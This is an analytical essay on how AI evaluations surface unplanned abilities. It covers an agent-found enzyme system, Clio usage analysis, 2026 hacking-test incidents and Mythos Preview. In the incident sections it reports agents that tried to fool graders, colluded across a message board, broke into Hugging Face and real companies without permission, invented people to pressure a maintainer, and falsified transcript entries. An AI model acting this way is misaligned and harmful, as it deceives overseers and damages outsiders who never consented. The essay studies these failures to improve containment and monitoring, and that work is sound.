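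Researchers asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked in parallel for about 21 hours. The agents narrowed nearly 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20, according to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang Mengran, 2026). One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known families, searched the literature and reported the find.

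The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. People confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce separate short RNAs during infection. They did not show that the enzyme is active, and nobody yet knows what the system does for the virus.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the technical report says that the search ran without human intervention, but that researchers then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". These accounts are compatible if Anthropic's claim covers only the search.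 Even in the search, people had chosen the enzyme family, which had already given biotechnology several useful tools.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team called them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. Its members regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by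 MIT Technology Review.

The dispute over credit matters to the Copenhagen team, but it matters less to the question of whether machines can find what a preset list leaves out. The search worked if Claude found the repeats without help, even though other people had found them first. But if Claude had learned about them from the Copenhagen team, the result shows only recall. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the agents' session records, Claude picked out the repeats by examining the DNA directly. This is fairly good evidence against simple recall, but something in Claude's training may still have led it to look there.

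A cleaner test would be to hide a few dozen invented oddities in a database and count how many the agents report. Because the oddities are invented, the model could not have learned about them beforehand.

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* summarises other biologists' complaint that Anthropic was celebrating the easy part, because anyone can find a strange cluster of genes and the real discovery lies in working out what it does. They are right that finding the cluster is not the discovery, but searching is still useful to a safety team because often nobody has time to do it. Fifty long free runs of a model produce more text than a small team can read, and an unlisted use may be somewhere in it.

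The same design could help with that. Agents would read the records of the free runs instead of DNA. They would be asked to report anything odd rather than look for a particular crime, and human reviewers would examine the twenty strangest reports. According to Bot Mutiny, the enzyme search used 215.6 million tokens, about as many as three typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, so computing costs would be a minor obstacle. The agents might still dismiss something important as ordinary, so the reviewers should also plant a few odd events of their own.

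### Sorting what people already do

Real users have purposes that a proposer might never think of. Companies hold records of millions of conversations with their models, but reading them would be slow and would seriously invade users' privacy. *Clio* (2024), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to study such records without deciding in advance what to look for.

Clio first instructs a model to summarise each conversation, for example by topic, and to leave out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to wedding speeches. The categories come from the conversations rather than from a list of risks. When the researchers tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they knew, it reconstructed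 the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

The researchers applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude. Much of the use was predictable, with web and mobile app development alone accounting for more than a tenth. Smaller groups included people who wanted their dreams interpreted or help running a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The abuse became visible only when someone looked at the accounts together. A test that examines one conversation at a time would have missed it because no single conversation broke the company's rules.

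Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. It drops any group with too few users or conversations, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. With a hypothetical minimum of fifty users, a new way to defraud pension funds would not appear as its own group until fifty people had used it, though the conversations might fall into a larger group with an innocent title. For safety investigations, Anthropic can trace some results back to individual accounts under tighter controls, but only once someone has a reason to look. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer uses but weaken users' privacy. Anthropic could measure this trade-off by adding invented conversations about a rare misuse and seeing how many it needs before they appear as a group.

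Clio also covers only conversations on the company's own service. It cannot show how people use downloaded models or what they do with an answer after the conversation ends.

Like any monitoring after release, Clio can find a use soon enough to deal with spam, but too late if the use could kill thousands of people the first time anyone succeeds. A successful attacker might also be the only person in the group. Records of ordinary use can still help prevent such an attack if testers use them before the next model's release. An analyst could remove personal information from a few hundred of Clio's less familiar groups and give their descriptions to the proposer as starting points for tasks to try on that model.

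## Containing live tests and studying what nobody planned

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people. The testers wanted to know how many challenges the agents could solve, and the scores did not show what else the agents had done.

An event like this can reveal an ability nobody had tested for or an unexpected willingness to break rules, but it may only reveal a fault in the test environment. An agent that uses an internet connection someone left open hasn't shown much ability, and if it thought the systems it reached were part of the exercise, it hasn't shown much willingness to break rules either.

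### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

ExploitGym is a set of 898 challenges in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran these challenges on several models with safeguards against hacking switched off. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each supposedly alone and without internet access.

On 8 July, a stuck agent asked for help on an internal server where the agents fetched software, and others answered. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took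 no payment, though the company could remove confidential information from their report.

The agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

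OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the challenges had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the challenges that agents discussed on the board. Some probably have no legitimate solution. The agents had worked out how to get the hidden texts without using the intended flaws, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject such answers. OpenAI's grader did not check how they got their answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

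In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had searched for secret information that would help them cheat. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it.

The agents' hacking was a stronger form of an ability that OpenAI was already testing. Their cooperation was more surprising. Agents with different challenges divided up the work, passed on their notes, and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have managed, even with much more time. A test that scores each agent separately cannot measure what agents can achieve together.

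The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

This willingness depended partly on training and the set-up. OpenAI had trained models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and thinks this led to the unauthorised cooperation. It also found that agents can be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore strong evidence about persistent agents with few safeguards, but a poor guide to how often the public product would do the same.

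The environment had faults too, including unknown flaws in the software server and challenges that may have been impossible. But the agents had to find and exploit the server's flaws themselves, so their escape is also evidence of ability.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

On 28 July, security staff at Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

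In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI had deliberately provided internet access so that agents could download tools, so no agent had to escape. The main finding is therefore that the agent was willing to deceive people without being told to. However, it had no instructions against deception, and AISI cannot yet say when it understood that it was dealing with real people. The evidence that it was able to deceive them is weaker because the deception failed, although AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

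In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. This mistake only partly explains the misbehavior, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

Ten runs in 122, or about 8%, is not a reliable rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

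### An internet connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking test runs for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest from April, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in test environments built by the security company Irregular. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

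In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. It had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it broke into the real one and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

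These incidents show little about how capable the models are. Anthropic describes the methods as basic, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the real site with the matching name was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in.

The evidence on willingness is mixed. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway, in two cases after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. It was the newest of the three, but Anthropic acknowledges that three models in three different situations cannot show that newer models behave better.

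Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later diagnosis is better because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after identifying the company as real.

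Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that experts quoted by CNBC thought the coverage was too dramatic because the testers had told the models to look for weaknesses. This is a fair point about the models' ability, but it doesn't excuse an agent that knows it has left the exercise.

Outsiders still do not know how many such incidents there were. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that OpenAI and Meta also reported break-ins during Irregular's tests. Irregular gave no total, but said that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's account.

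### Checks before the first run

Irregular's open connection lasted for months because both companies relied on a mistaken understanding of the set-up. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for a way out, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. They should supervise this closely and ideally run it inside a second closed environment. OpenAI's case supports the second environment in particular, because the agents found unknown flaws in an environment the company had already tested.

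Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since OpenAI's agents and some of AISI's had reason to think their challenges had none. If a scenario uses a fictional company, testers need to check its name again shortly before each test, because someone may have registered a matching web address since the previous test.

The prompt should state the limits of the exercise as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If an agent is told it has no access and that turns out to be false, it may conclude that everything it can reach is simulated, as happened on Irregular's networks. An instruction still applies if the connection is open. It also makes violations easier to interpret, because an agent that breaks an explicit rule has shown it is willing to do so, while one that acts on false information may be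 mistaken.

### A rule for stopping

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised staff that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood the board's significance, and agents had a new one running the next day.

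AISI, by contrast, ended every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of its alert. But it had noticed the misbehaviour only after three days, so a quick response did not remove the need to watch the tests as they ran.

OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because people who want to continue have to justify doing so. Testers could also agree on a few automatic triggers before they start, such as any contact with an outside system or any message between agents that are supposed to be separate. Either trigger would have stopped OpenAI's tests well before the attack. The rule should also name who can approve a restart and require that person to know why the test stopped.

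### Keeping records and reading them

AISI discovered its incident through network monitoring, not by reading what the agents had written. Testers need a separate, timestamped record that agents cannot alter, because transcripts can be incomplete or wrong. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined were missing small pieces, and none gave exact times for individual actions. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently only in small trials.

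Testers also have to read the transcripts. In ExploitGym, they could not have told from the scores alone whether an agent that passed had solved the challenge, or whether one that failed had attacked Hugging Face.

A small random sample will probably miss rare incidents. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have given a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Irregular adds that trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. Reviewers should start with runs where the network records show an outside connection or the challenge may have been impossible, and add a random sample to catch other kinds of surprise.

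AI systems can do much of the transcript reading, but not reliably. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It made errors, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. As with AI judges, using a model from another company and having people check its work would reduce this risk.

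Someone other than the person responsible for the score should look for events that the score doesn't measure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which leaves the people running them little time to look into anything odd. The observer could start by asking what the agents did that didn't affect their own results. At OpenAI, this would have revealed that some agents were sacrificing their own chances to help others. The observer also needs the authority to stop a run, or direct access to someone who has it, because OpenAI's late-May sighting shows that it isn't enough for somebody in the organisation to notice.

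### How much freedom to leave

AISI allowed internet access in its tests because a capable human attacker would have it too. Irregular makes the same argument for controlled access. A sealed network is an artificial condition, like those in military experiments, and it can hide a model's abilities. It can also hide what a model is willing to do, because AISI's agent could not have tried to deceive a maintainer if there had been none to contact.

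However, the maintainer had not agreed to take part, and neither had Hugging Face or the companies that Anthropic's models broke into. Unlike volunteers in a wargame, they could not accept the risks, because they did not know there was an exercise. The risk to them also grows as models become more capable, and by December two OpenAI models could break into a network that AISI had hardened.

Testers can allow much of the freedom that produced surprises without giving agents access to outsiders. OpenAI's agents chose their own methods, ran for days and found one another, all of which is possible in a sealed environment. Testers there can let misbehaviour continue to see how far it goes, whereas on the open internet they have to stop it at once. They could also include an impossible task on purpose, since such tasks seem to bring out behaviour that ordinary ones do not.

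Tests can use simulated outsiders in place of some real ones. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another model generated the result of every action. The trained model tried to break out and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same scenarios, perhaps because they are safer or because the simulation left something out. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may take greater risks than it would with real people, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching.

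The best compromise is to start in a sealed environment and connect to the internet only when a particular question requires it, with a short list of permitted sites and a monitor that can end the run. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Restricting access will miss surprises that depend on a site nobody thought to permit, but that is acceptable when the alternative is to experiment on strangers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

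### Questions from Brussels

After the summer's incidents, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, in an early test of its enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed the requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

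The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision might be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two days after that report, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

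It isn't clear that the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the tests became real-world tests once agents reached the internet. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned trial better than an escape. The companies' case for exclusion is weaker for any model that was already on the market at the time, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to the public.

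The exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory, since a company should be able to study a dangerous model before deciding whether to sell it. It is much harder to defend when the research damages someone else's systems. Still, a heavy fine could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its six runs by searching old transcripts, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. If the Commission imposes penalties, it should base them on the missing safeguards and reduce them for companies that search their records and report what they find.

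## Checking whether a surprising result is real and new

When a reviewer notices something odd in a transcript, it may be a dangerous ability, a lucky guess, a software fault or an old trick that the reviewer hadn't seen before, so someone has to check the result separately. The five checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that a result that fails an early check doesn't have to go through the rest.

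### Five checks

Testers should first rerun the original set-up to see whether a surprising result happens again. They should then try a version with different names, numbers and file formats, because the model may have read the answer in a file's properties or remembered it from training. Without these checks, an organisation can spend months studying a result caused by a bug in its own test.

If something happened once in 200 runs, its true rate may be about 0.5%, and testers would then need about 600 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. They should choose the number of runs beforehand, or they will be tempted to stop when the count suits them.

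Testers can sometimes check the model's output directly instead of asking it to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the proved theorem is the intended one. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from the US standards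 process, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026). These checks show that the attack works, but not how often the model could find another one.

The next check is whether people would get the same result without the model. The best evidence comes from a comparison group that has the same time, money and other tools, but not the model. Comparing against an older model costs less and shows whether the new release adds anything. Without this check, testers may credit the model with something people would have achieved with a search engine or a bigger budget.

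To find out how much a person steered the AI, testers need a timestamped record of every instruction, who chose the target, and who picked out the interesting result. They can then repeat the run without the hints. A result that depends on an expert's hint is still real, but it means a state laboratory could use the ability and a lone amateur perhaps could not. Without this check, an organisation may misjudge who could misuse the ability.

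Testers should check separately whether the result was already known and whether it was on the organisation's list. To find out if it was known, they should search the literature and ask specialists, who may have unpublished work, as the Copenhagen team did on the CRISPR-like enzymes. They can check whether it was listed only if they have the dated list from before the exercise. A trick that specialists have known for years may still be missing from the list, which means the list has a gap, not that anyone has made a discovery. Organisations that confuse the two questions may announce a known result as a discovery, or ignore a real gap in the list because the result was already known.

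The last check is whether the result holds outside the exercise, with real software, different people or an opponent who tries to counter it. Without this check, testers may mistake a flaw in the exercise for a real vulnerability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Mythos Preview, on general sale, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and tests, describes a "striking leap" over earlier models. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had checked millions of times. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, the model turned flaws in the Firefox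 browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with only 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, quotes the company as describing the model's cybersecurity ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders cannot inspect the training, but the explanation is plausible because finding a flaw to repair involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit.

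The ability was therefore a by-product of training, but evaluators were already looking for such skills. Anthropic had hacking tests ready, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the institute had tracked them since 2023. Mythos Preview's hacking ability is an example of the simplest kind of surprise, in which a listed ability turns out stronger than expected.

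How much people had steered the model was less clear. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who accepted some of the results but suspected hype, and couldn't tell how the model had been set up to find the flaws or what humans had contributed. A month later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quoted early users as saying that people still had to direct such models and check their results. But Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cited one user who said Mythos found more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did. So the model still needed steering, but apparently less of it and from less skilled people.

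The most careful outside assessment, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates exploiting flaws from finding them. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other tests were too easy to distinguish the two models.

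The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The security company AISLE says that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

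Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is a poor guide to how Mythos Preview would perform on ordinary software, where earlier tools have probably left more flaws to find.

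Epoch AI concludes that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them is unclear, and this seems right. To measure the gain in finding flaws, someone could give the old and new models the same unexamined code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. The new model seems to raise fewer false alarms, which saves experts a lot of time.

Mythos Preview partly passes the last check. The flaws were in real software, so they existed outside any exercise. The simulated company network, which the model took over in three of ten attempts, is weaker evidence. Truesec's *Mythos* points out that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools.

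### A trial with 153 novices

Red teams have long worried that models could help amateurs do dangerous biology, but exercises such as RAND's planning study judged only written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, shows how to test this worry in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI tools (76 people) or the internet and the leading AI models (77 people).

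The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals and safety training but no scientific instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

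People with AI did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

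The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it can't rule out a modest effect large enough to matter.

The models included Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all without their usual safety filters, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. Later models might do better. The 2025 models often gave wrong answers in the DNA sequence analysis task, a kind of mistake that newer models can stop making. Users are also getting more skilled, and 40% of those with AI in the trial never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Better models may help less with manual skill, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single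 model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

A trial like this will usually be out of date by the time it is published, but it can still help researchers interpret cheaper tests. They can give the same models a computer-based biology test and compare the scores with the trial's results to learn how much the test overestimates performance in the laboratory.

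### From a single find to a repeatable test

A newly discovered software flaw is impressive evidence, but testers can't use it to compare next year's model with this year's, because by then someone will have fixed and described it. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company first measured the model by having it attack unknown flaws, because no public test was hard enough. Within weeks, university researchers had produced two sufficiently difficult tests.

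One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model gets the faulty version and the repair, and has to build an attack. Every model gets the same scaffold, a limit of 300 turns and three trials. A program checks sixteen steps, so no person or AI judge has to decide what counts as success. It also changes the layout of the computer's memory between checks, so a model can't pass by copying an address. Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the standard scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's creators verified the results.

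Testers can check other surprising results the same way. They describe the ability in general terms, collect new examples of it and keep some of them secret. They fix the budget and the scoring rule, then run an older model for comparison. They need to do all this before they can sensibly choose a score that should raise the alarm.

ExploitGym, the other new test, counts a success only if the model uses the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text 226 times, but only 157 of these counted as successes because it got in by another route in the other 69. Excluding those 69 cases makes the measurement cleaner, but their transcripts are the ones worth reading for anyone looking for surprises.

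### A record that a second team could use

A second team can repeat the checks only if the first team wrote down what it did. The record below describes a fictional finding about recipes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Find | Given signed articles by twelve members of a cookery club, the model can often name the author of an unsigned recipe |
| Dates | First seen on 3 March; the list of risks dated 10 February has no entry on identifying authors |
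| Model | Exact version, medium reasoning setting, usual safeguards on |
| Tools and budget | File reader, no internet, 200,000 tokens per run |
| Instructions | First run: "Typeset these recipes for the club's book." Reruns: "Name the author of each recipe." |
| Human help | None before the model first named an author; a tester then wrote the instruction for the reruns |
| Materials | Five articles and five recipes from each member; testers deleted names and file properties after the first run |
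| Scoring | One point for each correct name; guessing would score about 5 out of 60 |
| Repeats | 41, 38 and 43 out of 60 |
| Without this model | Older model 17; three club members 22, 19 and 25; existing authorship software 31 |
| Already known? | Yes, researchers have long used software to identify authors |
| Outside the exercise | At a second club with 15 members, 19 out of 45; guessing would score about 3 |
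| Known failures | Recipes under 50 words; members who write together |
| Next step | Try longer texts from volunteers; propose an entry on anonymous authors |

The entry on materials is important because a second team that used the original files would repeat a mistake from the first run. Some of those files still had the author's name in their properties, so the first run proves nothing. The three reruns used the same 60 recipes and show only that the result is stable. The test with the second club is better evidence that the result applies to other people's writing.

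The ability isn't new, and existing software gets about half the names right. But anyone can now use it by typing a sentence, and it could be used to expose a whistleblower, so it belongs on the list.

### When to change the list

Testers should add a confirmed finding to the list of risks if it could plausibly cause serious harm and nothing on the list would lead anyone to test for it. If an ability already on the list turns out stronger than expected, it needs a harder test and perhaps a lower threshold for raising concern. A known ability with a new use needs a new scenario. If the result did not hold up outside the exercise, testers can record it and set a date to try again on the next model.

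When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the organisation should add a provisional entry to its list before finishing all five checks. It can delete the entry later if the result turns out to be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on prompts and tools, so organisations should expect to revise their lists often.

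The list had not kept up with what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic states in a footnote that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require it to restrict the release. The system card's summary of risks under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic acted on the finding anyway, which was the right decision. But a less cautious company, or one facing more competition, could have released the same model without breaking any such commitment. A finding important enough to stop a release should lead to a written threshold, so that the next decision depends less on who makes it.

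### A finding that outsiders cannot check

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they reported that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

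Outsiders can answer only some of the five questions. Two separate discoveries make a simple mistake less likely, although the statement doesn't specify whether the companies found the same weakness. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid. But the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had confirmed it. Outsiders don't know how much the researchers steered the models. They also can't judge whether the companies acted promptly, because they don't know when the discoveries happened.

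The biggest unknown is how dangerous the discoveries are in practice. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government bodies said the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use". Neither the government nor the companies have revealed whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Some people online feared that banks were days or weeks from disaster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

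Anthropic had published a different result that same week, a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack two of the newer standards. Beforehand, false rumours had spread that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, was broken. Once the papers were out, cryptographers could see that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

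The companies still had good reason to keep the other discovery secret. Organisations can take years to replace their encryption, and an attacker who learned just the algorithm's name would know where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

The companies could still reveal more without helping attackers much. They could let a few independent cryptographers, including some from outside the United States, examine the work in confidence and publish a joint opinion on how serious the weaknesses are. They could describe how much people guided the models, and set a date for reviewing what to publish. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full write-up now, using a method that the weaknesses don't affect, so that when the write-up appears, anyone can confirm that the companies haven't changed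 it.

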